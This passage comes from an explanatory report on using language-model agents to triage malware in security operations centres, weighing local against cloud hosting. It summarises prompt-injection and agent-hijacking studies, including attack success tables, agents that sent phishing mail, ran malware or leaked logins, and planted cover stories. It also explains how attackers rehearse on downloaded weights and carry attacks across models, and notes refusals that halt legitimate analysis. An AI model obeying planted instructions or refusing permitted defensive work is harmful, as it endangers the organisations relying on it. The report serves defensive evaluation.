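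The reviews caught several errors. The second round eliminated the invented "download" command and the false Tor address. In another sample, radare2 had replaced a slash with an underscore in the address of the attacker's server, and the Ghidra agent corrected it. Reviews can also keep a correct finding from being dropped. At first, only the Ghidra agent found some disguised strings in a sample of the WizardUpdate malware, but the other agents confirmed them when told to look for them.

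SentinelOne does not provide enough data to show how much the system improves accuracy. It lists four samples and gives no error rates, no comparison with a single agent on a larger set, and no count of correct findings that the agents wrongly rejected.

The tools in this system are partly independent because different developers wrote them, so a parsing error in one will often be absent from another. The agents are much less independent, because they all ran on Anthropic's cloud-hosted Claude models and each reads the previous agents' conclusions. SentinelOne describes this process as a cumulative chain of evidence, not a set of independent votes. The design is well suited to catching tool errors but not a cover story, because all four tools would extract the same false text and seem to confirm it, unless the SOC grouped their records by provenance.

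A SOC that wanted to copy the design with local models would face further problems. SentinelOne configured Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model, as a last resort. It warns that less capable models can reduce quality, although it credits the system's reliability to the pipeline rather than the model. One agent's input can exceed 100,000 tokens, at which point Talos's desktop computer was already running out of graphics memory. During an early run, congestion at the provider caused the coordinating agent to switch models partway through. A SOC should record which model produced each verdict, or it will have trouble explaining errors later.

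A check that uses different evidence is more likely than another model reading the same text to have different blind spots. A sandbox is the obvious candidate. Choi added sandbox logs to the evidence for 20 files, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the formula. Alerts rose from 5 to 7 on seven malicious Windows programs but fell from 6 to 5 on seven malicious Linux programs. The sample is far too small to show whether sandbox logs help, and the model still interpreted the logs.

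### The evidence on human review

A human analyst can also check the model's verdict. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. An analyst who reads only the model's report will probably repeat its mistakes.

In July 2026 Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* reported that security professionals with generative AI had done no better than beginners without it, but the study cited for this claim does not support it. The claim comes from Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, who cite a 2025 conference paper by Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, *I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot*. Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues observed 37 beginners trying to exploit flaws in small programs, 12 of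 whom chose to use a language model. They excluded experienced people and did not compare groups with and without AI.

Mattei and colleagues found that beginners often could not tell when a model was wrong. One asked a model to convert a short code into four letters, got an answer with one wrong letter, and based the next step on it. Seven participants made the opposite mistake and discarded correct answers because they suspected a hallucination. If a SOC only tells its analysts to distrust the model, they may discard more correct answers. The sessions took place in 2023 and 2024, so the models were much weaker than current ones.

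Raff and colleagues also write that training people about the risks of AI does not remove automation bias. They cite *Misplaced Trust*, in which Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults tasks such as comparing the sizes of crowds and telling similar animals apart. Even participants who knew a lot about machine learning, or who could see that the system had low confidence, followed wrong recommendations on problems that people usually got right. This is a good reason not to rely on a confidence value to warn an analyst that a verdict may be wrong. But the study compared people by what they already knew and did not test a training course, and none of the tasks involved security.

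Some evidence also favours human review. Doria and colleagues cite a study with 48 participants in which working with a language model improved reverse engineering. Those participants were solving a problem, though, rather than approving finished verdicts in a long queue. Raff and colleagues put an analyst's load at hundreds or thousands of alerts, while a detailed analysis of one program can take hours to weeks, and even experts may disagree about the right label. Nobody seems to have measured how often SOC analysts catch a language model's wrong verdict on malware.

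### What an analyst needs to see

An analyst with a few minutes cannot repeat the analysis, so the report has to make errors quick to find. To check a claim about what the program does, the analyst needs the code and its address, as in SentinelOne's reports. Anyone who checked the supposed address of the "download" command would have found that the command was not there.

A benign verdict is harder to check because it rests mostly on things the model did not find. The report should distinguish a check that ran and found nothing from a check that never ran. It should list tools that failed, functions the model did not receive and text that did not fit in the prompt. The analyst also needs to see where each reason for the verdict came from and whether ordinary software has verified it.

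If the sandbox or the antivirus product contradicts the model, or if one agent rejected another's claim, the analyst should see both conclusions displayed prominently. Showing the evidence before the model's label might also help the analyst form an opinion first, but this needs testing in a SOC.

None of this helps with alerts that close automatically, because no analyst sees them. A SOC could audit a random sample of them, but this rarely catches infrequent errors unless the sample is large. In the worked example, the model alone closes 9,425 files a day, of which 20 are malicious. A random sample of 100 has only about a 19% chance of including any of the 20. A sample of 1,000 has an 89% chance, but would triple the number of files people have to review. Auditing the closed files on which another tool disagreed with the model is more efficient. The SOC can also add known malware to the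 queue, using files recent enough that they are unlikely to be in the model's training data, and count how many the model closes.

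## How the risks differ in a cloud-hosted deployment

Choosing where a model runs is separate from choosing the model. In the cloud, a SOC can rent a closed model such as Claude or GPT-5.5, whose developer keeps the weights private, pay a provider to run an open-weight model, or install one on rented graphics processors. A cover story planted to mislead an open-weight model in the SOC's server room should also mislead the same model in a data centre, because planted text acts on a model through its weights and prompt. Hosting does affect who filters the text, who maintains the server, who can read the samples and how freely an attacker can practise.

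Most published studies of "local" and "cloud" models compare small open-weight models with large closed ones. Much of the difference they measure therefore comes from the models themselves and would remain if a SOC moved the same model to a cloud.

### Hijacking tests of open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tests how easily planted text can take over an agent, an attack it calls agent hijacking. In a 2025 evaluation, NIST reported that agents built on the open-weight R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In some tests, DeepSeek models sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

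A newer open-weight model did much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained attacks. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured the most effective one for each model and task on another set. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then developed new attacks for each model with an automated search. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

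CAISI ran the closed models through their providers' services, with the providers' safeguards on, and ran the open-weight models on its own cloud servers without adding safeguards. A SOC would get roughly these two configurations, so the comparison is useful for a purchasing decision. But it can't show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the providers' filters. GLM-5.2 also ran on data-centre graphics processors, so its results are weak evidence about a model that fits on Talos's desktop computer.

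A model can be good at finding software flaws and still follow instructions in a hostile file. CAISI put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, and later found that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 at developing software exploits. Both results measure ability and don't show whether a model would resist instructions hidden in the malware it analyses.

The widest comparison of open-weight models is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which Reflection AI tested its own model, Beam, and ten others with the same agent software. Each attack placed one fixed message in a tool's output, such as the body of an email. The message was written as if it came from the user and told the agent to complete the attacker's goal first, such as forwarding a security code. An attack succeeded if the agent completed that goal.

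Reflection AI tested models on two sets of tasks, MirrorDojo with 949 attacks per model and MirrorDyn with 560. It ran each set with and without a short warning in the prompt to treat tool output as data. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | MirrorDojo, no warning | MirrorDojo, warning | MirrorDyn, no warning | MirrorDyn, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
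| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

All of these models have open weights, yet the success rates of injection attacks against them range from zero to 45.4%. A SOC can therefore infer very little about a model's resistance to injection from its having open weights. GPT-OSS-120B deserves particular attention because it is the only model in the table known to fit on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and it remained the easiest to attack after the warning.

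Without an attack, adding the warning changed no model's task completion rate by more than seven percentage points, and some rates rose. But the tests used the same attack message for every model, with and without the warning, and nobody had adapted it to get around the warning. Reflection AI cautions that an attack success rate of zero means only that this message never worked in these tasks. The tasks also involved office work, and the tests included no closed models.

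A low attack success rate can be a sign that a model performs poorly in general. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another model in the test, followed the attacker's instructions in only 1.2% of MirrorDojo cases and 4.6% of MirrorDyn cases, but it also completed only 60.8% and 21.7% of the ordinary tasks when it was not under attack. A small local triage agent could likewise look safe because it fails to carry out most instructions, including the analyst's.

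### Size and numerical precision

Within a model family, larger models tend to resist attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Lupinacci and colleagues also concluded from their malware-installation tests that models with at least 70 billion parameters resisted direct requests and poisoned documents better than smaller ones.

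Between model families, size and ability are poor guides to how well a model resists attacks. Inkling 1T, which has about a trillion parameters judging by its name, did worst in Reflection AI's test. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between models' scores on a difficult science exam and attack success, and it could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the developer's training method matters more.

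Nobody seems to have published a test of the same model's resistance to prompt injection at different numerical precisions. The nearest evidence is Reflection AI's test of refusals, in which Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits per parameter, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and a SOC might see a larger drop when it compresses an 8-billion-parameter model to 4 bits.

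Before testing GLM-5.2 at eight bits, CAISI reproduced the developer's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the lower precision nor a server error had degraded the model's performance. A SOC can do the same with the model file it plans to run, and should add prompt injection tests, since a model can keep its benchmark scores and still become easier to mislead.

### What the "security paradox" experiment tested

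Migdal (2025) argues in *The security paradox of local LLMs* that people who choose local models for privacy end up with models that are easier to trick. This claim is common in discussions of local hosting, but the experiment behind it is narrower than the title suggests.

Migdal tested GPT-OSS-20B as a programming assistant. One prompt asked for a web server with a hidden function that would let an outsider run code on it. The model complied in 95% of 100 attempts with the most effective wording, and in 86% of 800 attempts with other wordings. Another prompt distracted the model with a string of quick questions before asking for a script that downloads and runs outside code, which worked in 43.5% of attempts. Migdal also made what he calls limited spot checks on GPT-5, a cloud model, but gives no counts. GPT-5 appeared to resist the first prompt, and the second sometimes worked, but less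 often than on GPT-OSS-20B.

In both attacks, the malicious request was the prompt itself. The results show that one small model will write dangerous code when a prompt disguises the code's purpose. Migdal explains how a developer might copy such a request from poisoned documentation, but he did not measure whether the model would obey it inside a document it was analysing, so the results do not give a success rate for planted text in malware triage.

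The experiment also can't show that local hosting caused the weakness. A provider could run GPT-OSS-20B in a data centre, and the same prompts would presumably work there. In effect, Migdal compared a small model with a large one. His warning still applies to many SOCs, because limited hardware is the usual reason for choosing a small model.

### Cloud-hosted models that failed badly

Renting a well-known closed model does not guarantee better resistance to hijacking. In Gray Swan's competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models working as assistants, programmers or operators of a graphical screen. An attack normally succeeded only if the model took a specific harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. Participants could see the conversation and knew the target action, so they had an easier task than a malware author would.

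Every model failed in some attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed, cloud-hosted model, had the highest failure rate at 8.5%, compared with 4.8% for the open-weight Kimi K2. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier failed in 51% of cases, the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B in 53%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5%.

For triage, the competition's main figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out harmful actions that didn't also meet the concealment test. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those attempts also met the concealment test. An agent in a SOC does damage as soon as it runs a harmful command, even if its report mentions the command afterwards.

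Rankings can also reverse from one test to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only cloud-hosted model that resisted the poisoned document in the malware-installation tests by Lupinacci and colleagues. All six OpenAI and Anthropic models installed the malware at least once, although later models from these companies did much better in the competition. The tests used different attacks and model generations, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a triage model.

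Choi and colleagues' cover story deceived one cloud model far more often than the other two, including on actual malware. A SOC that moved from a local model to a cloud service could therefore end up much better or worse off, depending on which model it rented. The best closed models seem clearly stronger than the small models most SOCs could run, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that cloud models are safe and local ones are not.

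### Rehearsing against downloaded weights

An attacker can practise on an exact copy of an open-weight model, imitate the rest of the pipeline with free tools and published triage prompts, and revise the planted text until it works. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, and the attacker is limited only by time and computing power.

An attacker with an exact copy of the model can also see from its token probabilities how close a failed attempt came. Crawford and colleagues used these probabilities to guide their search. Cloud services usually return the model's text and at most a few of its token probabilities, which makes this kind of search harder.

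Enough practice can defeat a model that resists most attacks. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, then at *p* = 0.5%, the competition's rate for Claude Opus 4.5, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of producing at least one working attack and 1,000 would have a 99% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are harder than others and attackers learn from their failures. The calculation still shows why the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of safety against someone who can practise for free.

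Reflection AI's fixed injection message succeeded against Beam about 3% of the time. Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. CAISI reached the same conclusion from its own tests and recommends testing each system with attacks optimised for it, because real attackers will look for its particular weaknesses.

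Attackers may also be able to rehearse on a public cloud service. In the competition, participants found attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts, but they had the developers' cooperation. An ordinary attacker would have to open accounts, pay for each request and work within usage limits, and would leave logs that investigators might later search. Migdal notes that providers often monitor prompts for malicious intent and that such tests may break their terms.

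An attacker can weaken these obstacles by using stolen accounts and spreading the attempts among them. A prompt asking for analysis of a suspicious file also looks much like a legitimate SOC request. Nobody seems to have published how often providers detect this kind of practice, so it would be unwise to rely on detection.

An attacker may not know which local model or prompt a SOC uses. Whether this protects the SOC depends on how well attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B and replayed them on other models. None worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks they replayed from Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time.

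An attacker who doesn't know which model the target uses can therefore develop an attack against a very resistant model and expect it to work fairly often on weaker ones. Hiding the name of a weak local model gives little protection against this. An attack developed against a weak model is less likely to work on a strong one, although most of Crawford and McClure's attacks also worked on a much larger model.

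Keeping the prompt secret may help more. Reflection AI's short warning cut the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-120B from 32.5% to 5.2% when the attack did not account for it. An attacker can test an attack against several common warnings, but not against every detail of a private prompt. A SOC should keep its prompt and evidence format out of public talks and code repositories, and assume that a determined attacker will make reasonable guesses about them.

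### Provider filters as a defence

A provider's filter is usually meant mainly to stop customers from misusing the model, for example to write malware. It may also block some planted instructions, especially ones that request something plainly dangerous. But a false statement that a file belongs to a security product contains nothing forbidden, so the filter is unlikely to block it.

The published tests don't show how much filters help against injection. CAISI left filters on for the closed models and had none for the open-weight models, so it did not test any model both with and without them. Measuring their effect would require running the same attacks on one model with the filter on and off, which normally requires the provider's help.

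Filters can also stop the analysis, as Cohen's refusal trigger did with Claude. Migdal mentions an experiment by Tom Burkert in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 refused to process prompts with disguised text. Such a refusal may protect a programming assistant from a hidden instruction, but it would be a serious problem in triage because malware authors routinely disguise their strings.

Providers' rules generally forbid help with creating malware but allow defensive work, and some providers relax their filters for security teams they have verified. A SOC should complete any such verification before it relies on a cloud model. It should also ask the provider what happens to its account if automated monitoring wrongly flags a stream of malware samples as misuse, since a suspension would stop all triage that depends on the model.

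With a local model, the SOC can choose its own filter and decide what happens when it flags something. It could send a file with suspicious text to an analyst, while a provider's filter might only return a refusal. But the SOC also has to build, test and update the filter itself, and Crawford and McClure found ways past their own.

Local hosting doesn't remove caution that the developer trained into the model. Reflection AI's Beam complied with only 70.8% of requests that the company classed as sensitive but permissible, which covered cyber offence and other subjects. Reflection AI also kept malware source code and collections of exploits out of Beam's training data, which could make it worse at recognising malware, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused a technical task in exploit development,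 which suggests that some open-weight models would refuse little of a SOC's work.

### Updates and repeatable results

Newer models can be far more resistant to attack than their predecessors. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 45% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 16%. Open-weight models can improve just as quickly. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed in 17.9% of Reflection AI's MirrorDojo attacks, and V4.1 Flash failed in none.

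A cloud customer can often switch to an improved model by changing a model name in a settings file. A SOC with a local model has to download the new version, check it, and perhaps buy more memory to run it. Many SOCs will postpone this, and malware that an attacker has tested successfully against the old model will keep working until the SOC changes the model or the pipeline.

Developers of closed models may also learn about attacks earlier. Gray Swan shared successful attacks with the developers that took part, to help them improve their models. It published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that did not work on any closed model. This is a reasonable compromise between openness and caution, but attackers can read them too. A SOC that runs the same version of Qwen has to wait for a new release or defend it some other way.

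A local model's stable behaviour also helps after a missed infection, because the SOC can rerun the sample with the same weights, prompt and software to look for the cause. Results may still vary slightly when a server processes several requests together, since this can change the numbers it computes, but the SOC knows which model it ran. A cloud provider, by contrast, may withdraw the model, as happened to Choi twice, or change the filter around it without changing the model's name.

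Renting an open-weight model from a provider can combine these drawbacks. The customer may not know the model's numerical precision, the server software or the safety settings. CAISI avoided commercial services when it tested GLM-5.2, and warns that tests run through them might give different results, especially for security. A SOC that uses such a service should ask for these details in writing.

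A fixed set of test files is useful with either kind of hosting. It should include old malware, harmless programs, planted instructions and cover stories. The SOC can run the set on a schedule and after every known change, and compare the verdicts with earlier ones. With a cloud model, this may be the only way to notice a change that the provider didn't announce.

### Monitoring and patching

Local hosting lets a SOC record more of an analysis, including the complete prompt, every tool call, the server's errors and any reasoning text the model produces. According to Dziemian and colleagues, leading providers typically do not show customers the raw reasoning. Reasoning text isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but it might show that the model treated a string as an instruction.

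A local installation also lets a SOC inspect the model's internal values while it runs, which a cloud customer can't normally do. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these values might help detect a hidden attack, but they did not test this, and few SOCs have the staff to build such a detector.

A provider sees less about each customer's case but can compare many customers. If the same planted text reaches 50 SOCs in one morning, the provider could in principle recognise a campaign where each SOC sees only a single odd file. Privacy terms may limit how far the provider can examine prompts for this, and there seems to be no public evidence that any provider warns SOCs about such campaigns. SOCs with local models could share the planted text with each other, as they already share other signs of an attack.

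A cloud provider's specialist team should be able to patch the inference server faster than a SOC that waits for a public warning. However, the customer usually can't check whether the provider has installed a fix, and one flaw in a shared service could expose many customers at once. The SOC also still has much of the maintenance to do, because the decompiler, the MCP connector and the packages that send requests run on its own machines. The Ghidra and LiteLLM problems would therefore have been just as serious for a SOC using a cloud model.

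### Availability during an attack

A local model can keep working when the SOC has no internet connection. This matters most during a serious intrusion, when defenders may disconnect the network on purpose. A SOC that depends on a cloud model would then lose access to it, unless the SOC had a separate connection for analysis.

Cloud services also have outages, usage limits and temporary shortages. During Gray Swan's competition, one open-weight model became temporarily unavailable because of problems with its hosting service. SentinelOne's coordinating agent had to switch models because of congestion at the provider. These are isolated examples, and nobody seems to have compared the reliability of local and cloud triage over a long period.

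A small local installation may be less reliable than a large provider on an ordinary day, since it often has one graphics processor and no spare. A flood of files can overload a local installation or use up a cloud customer's quota. Both deployments need a queue, a limit on input length and a way to triage files without the model.

### Exposure of samples and victims' data

The clearest difference between cloud and local hosting is data exposure, which is also the most common reason for hosting a model locally. Nohl writes in *Beyond Fable* that many security-testing clients, particularly in finance, government and critical infrastructure, do not want their source code sent to cloud services. They might object even more to sending the contents of an active investigation.

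The contract determines what happens to data sent to the provider. Large providers' business terms commonly rule out training on customers' prompts by default but allow the provider to store them for a limited time to investigate misuse. Some customers can negotiate terms that prevent this storage. The rules can differ between a chatbot, a business API and the same model on another company's cloud platform, so a SOC has to check the current terms for the exact service it uses. It also has to check how long the provider keeps text that its filters have flagged, because malware evidence is more likely than most business text to trigger them.

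Deletion terms don't protect data while the provider is processing it, and a court order could require the provider to keep records longer than planned. A malware sample may also contain information about people who never agreed to the transfer, such as the employees of another victim.

A local model avoids these risks only if the whole installation is local. An agent may still send text to an online search service or a cloud-hosted tool. An organisation can also expose a local model to strangers by accident, as shown by the thousands of open Ollama servers that Rapid7 found. A SOC that can't secure and monitor its own server might protect its data better with a good cloud provider.

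Cloud hosting also requires an outbound connection, which the SOC can limit to the provider's address and block on the machine that runs samples. If malware reached a machine with that access, it might still send stolen data to the provider through the attacker's own account, because the firewall would allow traffic to that address. A proxy that adds the SOC's key and rejects other keys would make this harder.

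### Private tenancy and mixed arrangements

Some cloud platforms offer closed models through a private network connection, with processing in a chosen region. The model's developer may then have no access to the prompts, so the platform's operator becomes the main outside company the SOC has to trust. This arrangement improves confidentiality, but it doesn't change the model's weights or make the model more resistant to planted text. The SOC also needs to ask which filters remain active and who can read their logs.

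A SOC can also rent graphics processors and run an open-weight model on them, as CAISI did for its tests. The SOC chooses the model version and the filter, and can run a much larger model than it could on its own premises. It also has to patch the server and check the model file, and an attacker can still test attacks on a copy of the same weights. Some rented processors encrypt data in memory, which makes it harder for the cloud company's staff to read, but a mistake in the SOC's own settings could still expose the server.

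Mixed arrangements use a local model for most files and a cloud model for some. Their value depends on which files go to the cloud. Suppose 100 malicious files arrive in a day, the local model classifies 20 of them as benign, and the SOC sends only the other 80 to a better model in the cloud. The SOC still misses those 20, however good the cloud model is. For the files it does receive, the cloud model can correct false alarms and provide better explanations.

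To catch that malware, the cloud model has to check benign verdicts. This could remove much of the benefit an attacker gets from rehearsing on the local model. In Dziemian and colleagues' replays, attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker might need a different attack to deceive both models. Their tests did not involve malware verdicts, and a cover story might transfer between models more easily than an instruction.

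Checking every benign verdict in the cloud would cost about $27,000 a day in the earlier example, where the local model calls 9,425 of 10,000 daily files benign. This assumes each check costs $2.91, the cost of one full analysis for Talos. A single prompt per file would cost much less than Talos's long series of tool calls, but the SOC would still send almost all its files to the provider.

A more practical arrangement is to send the cloud model only files judged benign despite contrary evidence, such as a sandbox alert or a signature that doesn't match the claimed publisher. If that came to around 80 files a day, it would be in the range where Canale found cloud hosting cheaper. Confidential documents could stay with the local model and an analyst.

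The SOC could also remove victims' names, passwords and internal addresses before sending anything. Automatic removal will miss some of them and can destroy clues the model needs. Sending only the list of imported functions and the sandbox's observations would expose less and would remove many of the strings that carry cover stories. Nobody seems to have tested whether the loss of evidence would outweigh these benefits.

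### The risks side by side

The table compares a model on the SOC's own hardware with one run by an outside provider. The last column describes how well the evidence supports the comparison for malware triage.

| Risk | Local model | Cloud-hosted model | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Resistance varies widely between models; small ones often fail | The best closed models resist most attempts, but others fail badly | Good for agents in general, limited for malware |
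| Cover stories | Small models were very vulnerable when judging source code | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most of them; two other models never gave a benign verdict | Moderate for cloud models, weak for local ones |
| Repeated evidence | Several tools can repeat one false string | The same problem, because it starts in the pipeline | Moderate, from small tests on cloud-hosted models |
| Rehearsal | Private and unlimited, on the exact weights | Possible, but with costs, limits and logs | Good for the method; no measurements of how well providers detect it |
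| Refusal triggers | No provider filter, but the model may still refuse | The provider's filter can stop the analysis | Weak: one small comparison |
| Very long files | Can fill the memory, delay other files or cause unnoticed truncation | More likely to cause a larger bill or an error | Calculations and known server behaviour; no attack tests |
| Misuse of tools | Depends on permissions; full isolation from the internet is possible | Depends on permissions; needs a connection to the provider | Good in laboratory tests; no public case from a SOC |
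| Server and model-file flaws | The SOC must check files and install fixes | The provider does most of this, but the SOC can't easily verify it | Good for flaws in local software, little on providers |
| Model updates | The SOC controls changes, but old weaknesses remain | Improvements arrive sooner; models can change or disappear | Moderate: replayed attacks and individual cases |
| Monitoring | Complete records, but only of the SOC's own cases | The provider sees many customers; the SOC sees less detail | Weak: mostly reasoning |
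| Availability | Works offline, but often on a single machine | More capacity, but outages, limits or suspension can stop it | Weak: individual cases |
| Exposure of samples | Data can stay inside if the SOC secures the whole installation | The provider receives the data under its contract terms | Clear in principle; no count of leaks from triage systems |
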